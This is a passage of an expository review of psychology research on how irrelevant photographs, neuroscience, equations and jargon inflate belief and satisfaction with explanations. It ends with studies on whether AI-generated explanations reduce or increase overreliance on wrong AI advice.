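All of these experiments measured learning rather than belief. The account of lightning was true, and the tests measured whether students could remember and use it. Forgetting how a cloud becomes charged doesn't in itself make a student more likely to accept a false explanation.

The findings do suggest how a seductive detail might lead a reader to overlook something. In the longer critique of the binary search program, the story of the bug in Java's standard library is such a detail. A reader who organises the critique around that story may never think to check which type of integer the program uses. But a reader who loses track of the argument might equally reject the critique.

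Newman and colleagues (2012) measured belief directly in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*. "Nonprobative" means proving nothing, and "truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for a feeling that something is true. Participants saw the names of celebrities and quickly judged a claim about each one, which was "This famous person is alive" for some participants and "This famous person is dead" for others. Some names appeared alone and others with a photograph of the celebrity at work. Such a photograph cannot show whether the celebrity has since died, and it doesn't look like scientific data, as a brain image beside an account of behaviour does.

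When the name was unfamiliar, a photograph made people more likely to answer "true" both to the claim that the celebrity was alive and to the claim that the celebrity was dead. This suggests that the photograph lowered their threshold for saying "true" without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. If photographs had simply made celebrities seem more alive, they would have reduced belief that the person was dead.

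Short, uninformative descriptions of the celebrities had an effect similar to that of photographs. Photographs also raised belief in trivia claims, such as the claim that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump. Participants judged the claims quickly, mostly could not settle them from memory, and had no chance to look anything up. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about readers who can check a claim and do.

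In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (Fenn, Newman and colleagues, 2013), people judged trivia claims, half of them shown with photographs, and then judged the same claims 48 hours later without photographs. Both times, they were more likely to believe the claims that had originally appeared with a photograph.

A photograph might raise belief in a claim because it makes the claim easier to picture, or because people treat it as a small piece of evidence. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested these explanations with comparisons such as "lizards live longer than frogs." If people treat photographs as evidence, a picture of either animal should raise belief. If ease matters, a picture of a lizard should raise belief, because readers think first about the subject of the sentence, while a picture of a frog should get in the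 way. Photographs of the subject raised belief and photographs of the other item lowered it, as the second explanation predicted.

Related but uninformative material therefore varies in how much credibility it adds to a claim, and it can make the claim less credible if it brings the wrong thing to mind. The benefit of a photograph also depends on comparison with other claims, so a vivid but irrelevant detail should add the most credibility when it helps the reader imagine what the claim describes and the surrounding claims have no similar detail.

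## Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations, from 2008

In 2008, two groups of psychologists reported that people think more highly of an explanation or a piece of research when it comes with neuroscience. One group added irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations of behaviour, and the other put brain images beside articles. Both findings became known as the seductive allure of neuroscience. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect of the sentences many times, although it is fairly small. They have mostly failed to reproduce the effect of the images.

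### The curse of knowledge

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, wrote explanations for 18 well-established findings in psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when the true figure is 50%.

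The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others". This is circular, because it repeats the finding without giving a cause.

The good and circular explanations each also came in a version that began with neuroscience, citing brain scans and attributing the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) explains that this addition was irrelevant mainly because it restated in neuroscientific terms what readers already knew from the description. Learning where in the brain people think about their own knowledge does not explain why they misjudge what others know.

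Eighty-one novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 experts rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations but did little or nothing to raise their ratings of good ones. It did not improve the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

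Irrelevant neuroscience narrowed the gap between novices' and students' ratings of good and circular explanations, because the circular ones gained most. If both kinds had gained equally, people would have rated more generously but been no worse at telling them apart.

The course apparently did not protect the students, although there were only 22 of them, too few to be very confident of this. The experts were presumably also more practised than the novices at judging research in general, so their knowledge of neuroscience may not have been all that protected them. The study still attracted wide attention, and the blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, counted it among the most blogged-about psychology papers of the year.

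### Brain images

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007; in print 2008) tested pictures instead of sentences. In the first of three experiments, 156 students each read three invented news articles about brain research, one with no picture, one with a bar graph and one with a brain image. Every article drew a conclusion that its data did not support. One article's conclusion was that watching television improves mathematical ability, on the grounds that television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The students rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. They rated articles with a brain image highest, and articles with a bar graph no higher than those with no picture.

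The second experiment compared the brain image with a colourful map of brain activity that was about as complex but looked less like a brain. The brain image did better by 0.20 standard deviations, but this difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect criminals. Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, by 0.26 points on the four-point scale, or 0.40 standard deviations.

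The pictures in McCabe and Castel's first two experiments were not quite equivalent in the information they gave, though McCabe and Castel considered them so. In the television article, the bar graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, whereas the brain images showed that watching television and doing arithmetic activated similar places within it. The article's argument rested on that similarity, so readers had some reason to think the argument was better supported with the brain images, even though the conclusion still did not follow.

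McCabe and Castel acknowledged that their effects were not large, but many who cited them were less careful. Writers in an education journal, for example, said that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe a statement, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, collected several such exaggerations. They had hoped to build on the original finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, including online workers, university and high school students, and members of the public. They used the BBC article because it had produced the largest effect. In McCabe and Castel's data, the image had unexpectedly helped more when the article also quoted experts who criticised the claim, so half of the new experiments included this criticism.

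When Michael and colleagues combined their results with the original ones, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale. The difference was significant in only one of the ten experiments, which had 68 participants. In the largest experiment, with 529 participants, the difference was 0.04 points.

In *Look Again*, Hook and Farah (2013) also found little evidence for the allure of brain images in three experiments with 988 people. In the first, 180 people read descriptions of invented studies with a brain scan, a photograph or a bar chart. The type of picture didn't significantly affect how sound the reasoning seemed, but it did affect how interesting and innovative the research seemed. With all the measures considered together, people rated the studies with brain scans more favourably.

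Hook and Farah also tested a popular theory that brain images fascinate people because most people think of the mind as separate from the body and are surprised to see it at work in the brain. But the type of picture affected people in much the same way whether or not they thought of the mind as separate from the body.

Brain images have little effect on belief, whereas photographs of celebrities at work make people more likely to believe claims about those celebrities, even though the photographs also prove nothing. Michael and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the photograph experiments, suggested that pictures help when people can connect them to something they already know. A picture of the frontal lobes may not help someone who doesn't know where they are.

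Another possibility was that the public had grown sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. In that case, irrelevant neuroscience sentences should also have lost their effect. Michael and colleagues tested this by repeating the sentence experiment five times, with bad explanations and 797 participants in total. Ratings were higher with neuroscience in all five experiments, and significantly higher in four. The combined estimates below include the original results.

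| | Brain image beside an article | Neuroscience in a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments | 10 | 5 |
| New participants | 1,971 | 797 |
| Rating scale | 1 to 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Average increase | 0.07 points | 0.40 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Increase as a share of the scale's range | 2.4% | 6.7% |

These results are not a fair comparison of pictures and words. The BBC article was about brain scans, so its readers had already met plenty of neuroscience before they looked at the image. The sentences were added to explanations that had not mentioned the brain. Perhaps an image adds little when the text already contains neuroscience.

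### Length and relevance

In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) pointed out that in the experiment with sentences, the versions with neuroscience were longer and the extra words interrupted the explanation. The extra words also made the circularity harder to spot. In the version without neuroscience, the curse of knowledge happened "because" people make mistakes about what others know, which is plainly a repetition. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduced the frontal lobe, and the repetition moved to a separate sentence, where it was no longer presented as the cause. Readers might have missed it there even if the extra words had been about something other than neuroscience.

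Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the explanation as it was and put the irrelevant neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end. In their first experiment, 91 students rated 18 explanations on a seven-point scale. The added sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, more than the 0.70-point difference between good and circular explanations. A brain image below the sentence added a further 0.05 points, which was not significant.

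The second experiment examined length by ending some explanations with an irrelevant sentence about social science, such as the claim that industrialisation influences how people perceive complex objects. The 90 students rated explanations with neuroscience 0.31 points higher than those with social science, and 0.48 points higher than those with no addition. This time, the advantage of good explanations over circular ones was larger, at 0.80 points. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, likewise found in a study of 322 people that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying.

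Length was still a possible confound in some later studies. Im and colleagues (2017) found that articles about education were rated higher when they included both neuroscience text and a brain image. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected that participants might simply have preferred longer articles with more pictures.

Good reasoning did not protect students much from the influence of irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave their students logic problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. In the second experiment, students who did better on these tests were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but the tests hardly predicted how much neuroscience raised a student's ratings. In signal detection terms, it seems that better reasoners discriminated better but still became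 more generous when irrelevant material was added.

Relevance is harder to deal with than length because readers have to judge for themselves whether a sentence matters. Leong and McKenzie (2020), in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, propose that people assume the neuroscience is informative because they see no other reason for a writer to include it. This assumption is often sensible, since most writers do not mention brain regions at random, and a reader who knows little about the brain cannot tell whether the frontal lobe has anything to do with the curse of knowledge.

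On this view, novices reasonably trusted the writer to include only relevant information, but the experimenters had deliberately added an irrelevant sentence. The experts did not need to rely on that trust because they could see that the sentence added nothing. This makes the novices' mistake more understandable, but the same trust would still mislead them when a writer adds technical material for effect.

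### Satisfaction, agreement and verdicts

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. The experiments added neuroscience as text, images or both, and measured outcomes ranging from satisfaction with an explanation to the decisions of mock jurors. The average effect of adding neuroscience was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31.

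Results varied widely around that average. Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that 87% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. The true effect in a new experiment of this kind might be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. When they removed eight unusual results, the average fell to 0.20 and the range narrowed to between 0.00 and 0.40. They also found signs that some weak results had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower still. The effect shrank slightly over the years, but chance could explain the decline.

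Text had a stronger effect than images, as the replications would suggest. With unusual results removed, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations when the same people judged material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 when each person saw only one kind. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) found that a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation when people had first seen a version without one, but had no effect on people who saw the image first. Readers outside the laboratory rarely see two versions of the same explanation, so 0.18 is probably the better guide to ordinary reading.

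The effect also depended on what the researchers asked. Among people who saw material only with or only without neuroscience, the neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement by only 0.09. If ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of the version with neuroscience would be higher than a random rating of the version without it about 58% of the time for satisfaction, quality or understanding, and about 53% of the time for agreement.

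This contrast should be treated with some caution, because Bennett and McLaughlin noticed it only after looking at the results. The question asked is also confounded with the material used, since 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement were the brain-image experiments of Michael and colleagues and the one they had replicated. The low figure for agreement might therefore be due as much to the weak effect of images as to people's reluctance to change their minds.

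Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) provide better evidence because they measured several of these outcomes in the same research. Irrelevant neuroscience did not make the material more convincing. It slightly improved ratings of the material's quality and raised people's sense of having understood it by 0.94 standard deviations, but it did not make them better at finding a flaw in the research they had read about.

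Most of the experiments on satisfaction also assumed the findings were true. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told their students that every finding came from solid, replicable research, and asked them to judge only the explanations. The curse of knowledge, for example, is real, so a student who liked a circular explanation of it had not come to believe in something false. The small effect on agreement is a closer guide to how irrelevant neuroscience influences people who are deciding whether the thing being explained exists at all.

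Evidence from mock jurors is mixed on whether neuroscience sways verdicts in court, where its allure once seemed likely to do the most harm. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) found more guilty verdicts when the evidence included lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, than when it included a polygraph or a thermal image of the face. The difference disappeared when a cross-examination criticised the methods. Hook and Farah point out that these jurors read about the scans but never saw one. In other studies they review, neuroscientific testimony influenced jurors, but adding brain images did not increase its influence.

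Verdicts are also hard to interpret. Evidence of a damaged brain may make a violent defendant seem less to blame but also more likely to offend again, and these effects can cancel each other out. Such evidence may well be relevant to the case, so a juror who gives it weight is not necessarily being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, as the novices were.

### Which explanations gain, and for whom

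If irrelevant neuroscience mainly makes bad explanations more convincing, it makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. The 2008 experiment suggested that it does. But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding neuroscience improved ratings of good and circular explanations by similar amounts in each of their first three experiments, whether they compared it with no addition, with social science or, in the third experiment, with other natural sciences such as genetics and physics. Michael and colleagues could not compare the effects on good and bad explanations because they had repeated only the half of the 2008 experiment that used bad ones.

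In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in two ways. The first was a demonstration they had used in a course on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. The explanation was either good or circular, with or without added neuroscience. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The circular one averaged −0.04 without neuroscience and 0.07 with it.

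The best-known example of the effect hardly worked on these students, who seem to have marked the good explanation down for the irrelevant addition, much as the experts did in 2008. The gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations still narrowed. Results varied widely from one year's class to the next, and a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part. A single class could easily have given the opposite impression, which is a reason for caution about the results from the 22 students in the original study.

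The second study was an online experiment in which 430 people rated explanations of all 18 findings. Väth and colleagues predicted in advance that neuroscience would have less effect on people with more expertise, and the results confirmed this. People with less expertise gave higher ratings when an explanation included neuroscience, and the most expert gave lower ones. The estimates imply that the benefit disappears somewhere between a degree in the natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field.

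Väth and colleagues put general education and training in neuroscience on a single scale, so their result does not show exactly which knowledge protects people. Other research suggests that people need knowledge of the right subject. Hopkins and colleagues (2019) found that scientists from other fields were still susceptible, and several studies have found the same of people with only an introductory knowledge of neuroscience.

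Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that circular explanations gained more from irrelevant neuroscience than good ones did. With 430 participants instead of the planned 1,000, they might have missed a modest difference. Still, the result agrees with those of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, and it makes a general rise in ratings more likely than a special benefit for bad explanations. In signal detection terms, neuroscience would then lower people's threshold for approving an explanation but leave their ability to tell good explanations from bad ones roughly unchanged.

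Participants were poor at telling good explanations from circular ones to begin with. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and even some experts gave high ratings to explanations that only repeated the finding. Ratings also varied about as much across the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations. An experiment that uses only a few of these findings could therefore show a large effect or none, depending on which ones it includes.

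Laypeople tend to find an explanation of behaviour somewhat more satisfying when it mentions the brain, even if the mention is irrelevant. This part of the 2008 findings has held up, but it is less certain whether other sciences have the same effect. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) reported that people also prefer, for instance, biology explanations that include irrelevant chemistry. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce that result in three preregistered experiments, some of which used identical materials. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, from 2023. Its participants also did not significantly prefer good explanations to bad ones, so it may have been a poor test of what makes an explanation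 appealing.

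## Why technical terms and underlying mechanisms satisfy readers, from 2012

Like brain science, mathematics can impress people who can't assess it. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers there admired mathematics they could not follow, and tested this with a meaningless equation.

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one of the abstracts, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence from a paper on reaction times, containing a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and an equation. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could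 stand for. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation significantly improved opinions of the research among people from the humanities, the social sciences and "other" fields, but not among people with technical degrees. Only sixteen participants came from medicine, too few to draw conclusions about that field. Experience reading research did not weaken the effect, since participants who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

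Eriksson presumed that people without mathematical training find it hard to criticise meaningless mathematics, but cautioned that the experiment did not test this, since people with technical degrees may differ from others in more than their training. Readers could also have noticed the problem without any mathematics, by asking what sequential effects had to do with sharing turtle meat or looking for work after prison.

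### Length and deeper levels

To separate the appeal of neuroscience from that of length, Weisberg and colleagues lengthened explanations without neuroscience and shortened those with it. On a scale from −3 to 3, long versions scored 0.22 points higher than short ones, and explanations with neuroscience scored 0.23 points higher than those without. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones, so length and neuroscience each had about a third as much effect as quality.

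The same researchers tested whether neuroscience appeals because of its vocabulary. Some participants read explanations that used only general phrases such as "brain scans", while others read versions with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both versions averaged 0.29, so the technical terms added nothing, while explanations that didn't mention the brain averaged −0.03.

Weisberg and colleagues also showed people a good explanation and a circular one together and asked which was more satisfying, or whether they were equal. People chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. They could still tell the explanations apart when both included irrelevant neuroscience. They chose the good one less often when only the circular one included it, and this effect appeared mostly among undergraduates,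 some of whom gave the brain as their reason for choosing.

If vocabulary is not what attracts readers, they may like the reference to a more basic level. Explanations that make such a reference, such as explaining behaviour by the brain or a disease by chemistry, are called reductive. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people like reductive explanations in general in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ordered six sciences from the top level down: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They then wrote explanations for 24 findings. Some used only the finding's own science, and others added irrelevant information from the next level down. All the versions for a given finding were within four words of each other in length.

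One finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob more when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that males defend their territory during the mating season and bob as a sign of aggression. The bad one was that the males are looking for mates, and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions of both ended with the statement that aggressive behaviour is associated with high testosterone. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a lizard would treat another male as a threat.

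On a scale from −3 to 3, the 259 participants gave reductive explanations an average rating of 1.26 and other explanations 1.04. Quality affected their ratings much more, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. Weisberg said of this research in the University of Pennsylvania's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science* that people can tell good explanations from bad, and that reductive detail gives either kind "a bump".

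The evidence for a general preference was weaker than the average suggests. When each science was considered separately, the increase was statistically significant only for psychology. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience showed increases that were not significant. In social science, ratings were lower when the explanation included psychology (0.90) than when it did not (1.13).

Prestige could explain some of this. Participants rated neuroscience above even physics for rigour, difficulty and standing, so it had the most prestige to add to psychological explanations. But they also ranked psychology above the social sciences, and adding psychology to social science explanations did not make them more appealing. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations in terms of persons, whatever the subject. The results outside psychology were already weak, which makes it less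 surprising that Wilson and colleagues could not reproduce the preference. They concluded that it may be weaker than psychologists had thought, and may be changing over time.

### Jargon in place of a missing step

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) gives a more detailed account of why technical language satisfies people. Jargon here means specialist terms that the reader cannot explain. Earlier research seemed to conflict, because some studies found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, while others, using different material, found that it made them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people to find out when each result occurs and why.

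One of their questions was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. The plain answer was "Food waste in landfills undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases." This is nearly circular, because anyone who accepts the question already knows that the waste somehow produces the gases. The jargon version added "(specifically, hydrolysis and acidogenesis)" after "transformations". A complete answer explained that the waste breaks down into simpler molecules, microorganisms turn these into acids, and where there is no oxygen, bacteria turn the acids into methane.

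The first three experiments had more than 730 participants each and covered three topics, including why some sweets give off light when crushed. One used circular explanations, another used partial ones that sketched a mechanism, and the third used complete ones. In each, the researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with jargon while keeping the length the same. The table shows jargon's effect on the average ratings, which were on seven-point scales.

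| | Circular | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, jargon added | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon added | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the three of 0.10 or less. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when it did not make them longer. It had no effect on the other explanations or made them less satisfying. Even with jargon, circular explanations were still less satisfying than complete ones.

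Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when a circular explanation leaves something out, then assume that an unfamiliar term supplies it. To test this, they had 1,014 people rate how satisfying explanations were and how much they seemed to have gaps. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps, but it left satisfaction with complete explanations unchanged. The change in perceived gaps statistically accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction.

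Perceived expertise can't be the whole reason that jargon makes some explanations more satisfying. Jargon made writers look more expert whether or not their explanations were complete, but the complete explanations became no more satisfying.

Even invented technical terms made circular explanations more satisfying. In an experiment with 509 people, Cruz and Lombrozo scrambled the letters of real terms, turning "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Adding these invented terms to circular explanations still raised satisfaction by about 0.4 points, roughly half the increase from real terms in the previous experiment. Another 1,012 people each rated one explanation presented as a social media post, and invented jargon raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points. These participants had just seen two other posts, one with jargon and one without, so they could still make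 comparisons.

The account has two problems. People rated gaps and satisfaction together, so both ratings could reflect one overall impression, and the statistical link between them would then not show that one caused the other. Partial explanations also left out steps, so jargon should have made them at least a little more satisfying, but it did not. Perhaps readers only notice a gap when an explanation contains almost nothing else. The finding that jargon helps only circular explanations may also depend on the material. Irrelevant neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones in some experiments, but helped both about equally in others.

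Readers who respond this way may be reasonable. Most people know that a hospital scan can show a tumour without knowing how, and they rely on someone else knowing. A technical term can indicate what an expert would be able to explain. In the first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true, which Cruz and Lombrozo count as a benefit. But all of this depends on the term being genuine and relevant. Cruz and Lombrozo expect sceptical or better-informed readers to respond differently, and they suggest that jargon might also hide other defects, such as weak evidence, but they tested neither idea.

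### Trying to explain it oneself

If jargon satisfies readers by hiding a gap in an explanation, it should satisfy them less once they see the gap. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of exposing it.

In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation before and after they had to answer a question about it, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. In the other, 512 people rated circular explanations before and after writing their own explanations for the same questions. People initially rated circular explanations with jargon higher than those without it, but the gap fell from about 0.95 to 0.55 points after they answered the question, and from about 1.1 to 0.5 points after they wrote their own explanations.

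Each exercise roughly halved the effect of jargon but did not remove it. Some of the reduction may have other causes, such as the impression made by a strange word fading on its own. Neither experiment had a group that simply waited and rated the explanations again, and in the writing experiment people gave their second rating some time after reading the explanation.

People who had read jargon initially expected to write better explanations, but they lowered their estimate by 0.42 points after trying. In a subsample of 374 people whose answers met the researchers' standards, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any of the terms they had just read.

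Another 421 people rated the quality of the explanations that participants had written. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those by people who had read only plain text. Explanations by people who had read the jargon but left it out had no significant advantage.

Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make people overrate their own explanations, but people underrated them in every condition. In an exploratory analysis, they found that people who dropped the jargon could barely predict, before writing, how well others would rate their explanations (a correlation of 0.06). After writing, the correlation rose to only 0.16.

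The exercise may also change people's opinion of an explanation more than their opinion of what it explains. A well-known 2013 study reported that people take less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy works. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to replicate that result, with more than 1,000 people in total, and none of the key effects was significant. By analogy, an evaluator who tries and fails to restate a critique might think less of the critique but still believe the flaw it describes is real.

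### When jargon repels readers

Communication researchers have mostly found that jargon does harm. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 American adults three paragraphs, each three sentences long, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the printing of living tissue. One version of each paragraph contained ten technical terms, and the other used simpler words instead.

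People found the technical version harder to process, rating its ease at 4.57 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.27 for the plain one. Those who found the text harder resisted it more; for example, they were more likely to agree that the messages were not very credible or tried to pressure them. People who resisted more saw greater risks in the technologies and supported them less. In Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020), Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, says that readers who struggle with jargon "start to counter-argue".

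Jargon had modest indirect effects. It increased resistance by about 0.2 points through difficulty, and reduced support by less than 0.1 points through difficulty and resistance together. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure of the causal order because they did not measure these responses over time.

Half of the participants could see a term's definition by moving the cursor over it, but this did not make the text feel easier to read. The researchers took this as evidence that jargon is harmful even when people know what it means. But Shulman told Social Science Space that participants chose not to look at the definitions. If so, the experiment shows that people skip optional definitions, but not whether reading them would help.

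*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020) adds that jargon lowered people's interest in science and their sense of having understood. The participants were the same 650 people, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, so this is not independent confirmation.

Readers may hold the difficulty of a text against its subject rather than the text itself. *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* (Braccia, 2026) describes a later experiment by Bullock in which more than 1,000 people read expert testimony from an invented fraud trial. Some read legal terms such as "fraudulent conveyances", and others read plain equivalents such as "debt transfers". Jargon made the testimony harder to process, and people who found it harder were more likely to vote guilty, though less confident in their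 verdict. Bullock suggests that they mistook their discomfort for a sign that something was wrong with the defendant. Readers of a critique who made the same mistake would judge the work under review more harshly.

Plain language might also carry a risk. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reviews research on the "easiness effect". In several studies, people who read simpler accounts of science found them more credible, felt more able to judge the claim themselves and were less inclined to ask an expert. According to *From complexity to clarity* (2024), people also judge scientists to be more intelligent when their work uses common words instead of complex ones.

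The largest recent test did not confirm the worry that avoiding jargon makes readers overconfident. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and asked whether they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. The researchers expected to reproduce the adverse effects of avoiding jargon but could not. Readers did attribute more integrity and goodwill to writers who used less jargon. Removing jargon may make people overrate their own judgement in some circumstances, but it does not do so consistently.

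### How easy prose and hard terms can both persuade

People trust what is easy to read, but they are also impressed by words they don't understand. These findings seem contradictory, in large part because they come from different kinds of text. Bullock and colleagues replaced understandable words with ten technical terms in three sentences. Cruz and Lombrozo got their best results by adding a term or two to a short, otherwise easy sentence, which did not significantly reduce how comprehensible people found it. For example, "Food waste undergoes chemical transformations (hydrolysis)" is as easy to read as the same sentence without the term, so an explanation of this kind can benefit from both ease and jargon.

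Jargon seems to help only when readers sense that something is missing, know too little about the term to tell whether it supplies the missing part, and trust that the writer included it for a reason. Jargon hinders an explanation that is already complete. When readers know the subject, as the neuroscientists did in 2008 and many of Eriksson's technical graduates presumably did, irrelevant material doesn't help and may reduce the writer's credibility. The trust condition is the least certain, because it rests on Cruz and Lombrozo's expectation, not on an experiment.

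Ease of reading can persuade people even when an explanation has no gap, or when there is no explanation, as when people rate single trivia sentences. It matters most when other statements are harder to read and when people don't realise where the ease comes from.

The two also affect different judgements. In experiments on ease, people generally judge whether a statement is true. Eriksson asked people to judge the quality of research, and Cruz and Lombrozo relied on how satisfying people found an explanation of something they had been told was true. Irrelevant neuroscience raises satisfaction much more than agreement, and the same may be true of jargon. There is good evidence that a technical term can make a poor explanation feel adequate, at least when the explanation is circular, but much less evidence that it can persuade a doubtful reader that the thing being explained is real.

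## Explanations written by AI systems and the errors people accept, from 2021

The experiments on neuroscience and jargon mostly measured how satisfying people found an explanation of something true. In research on AI advice, people decide whether an answer is right, which is closer to what an evaluator does. Many researchers hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, which is following wrong AI advice when the person would have done better alone. If a system only labels a mole "melanoma", the patient has nothing to examine, but if it also gives reasons, the patient may notice that they make no sense and reject the answer.

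In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020; final version 2021) pointed out a weakness in earlier studies that had found people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In those studies, the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one of them, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they had understood the explanation.

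Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. But people who saw explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer and confidence level, because explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

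Language models then made fluent written explanations easy to produce. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. The crowdworkers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong, and Si and colleagues warned that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages.

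### Sources and visible contradictions

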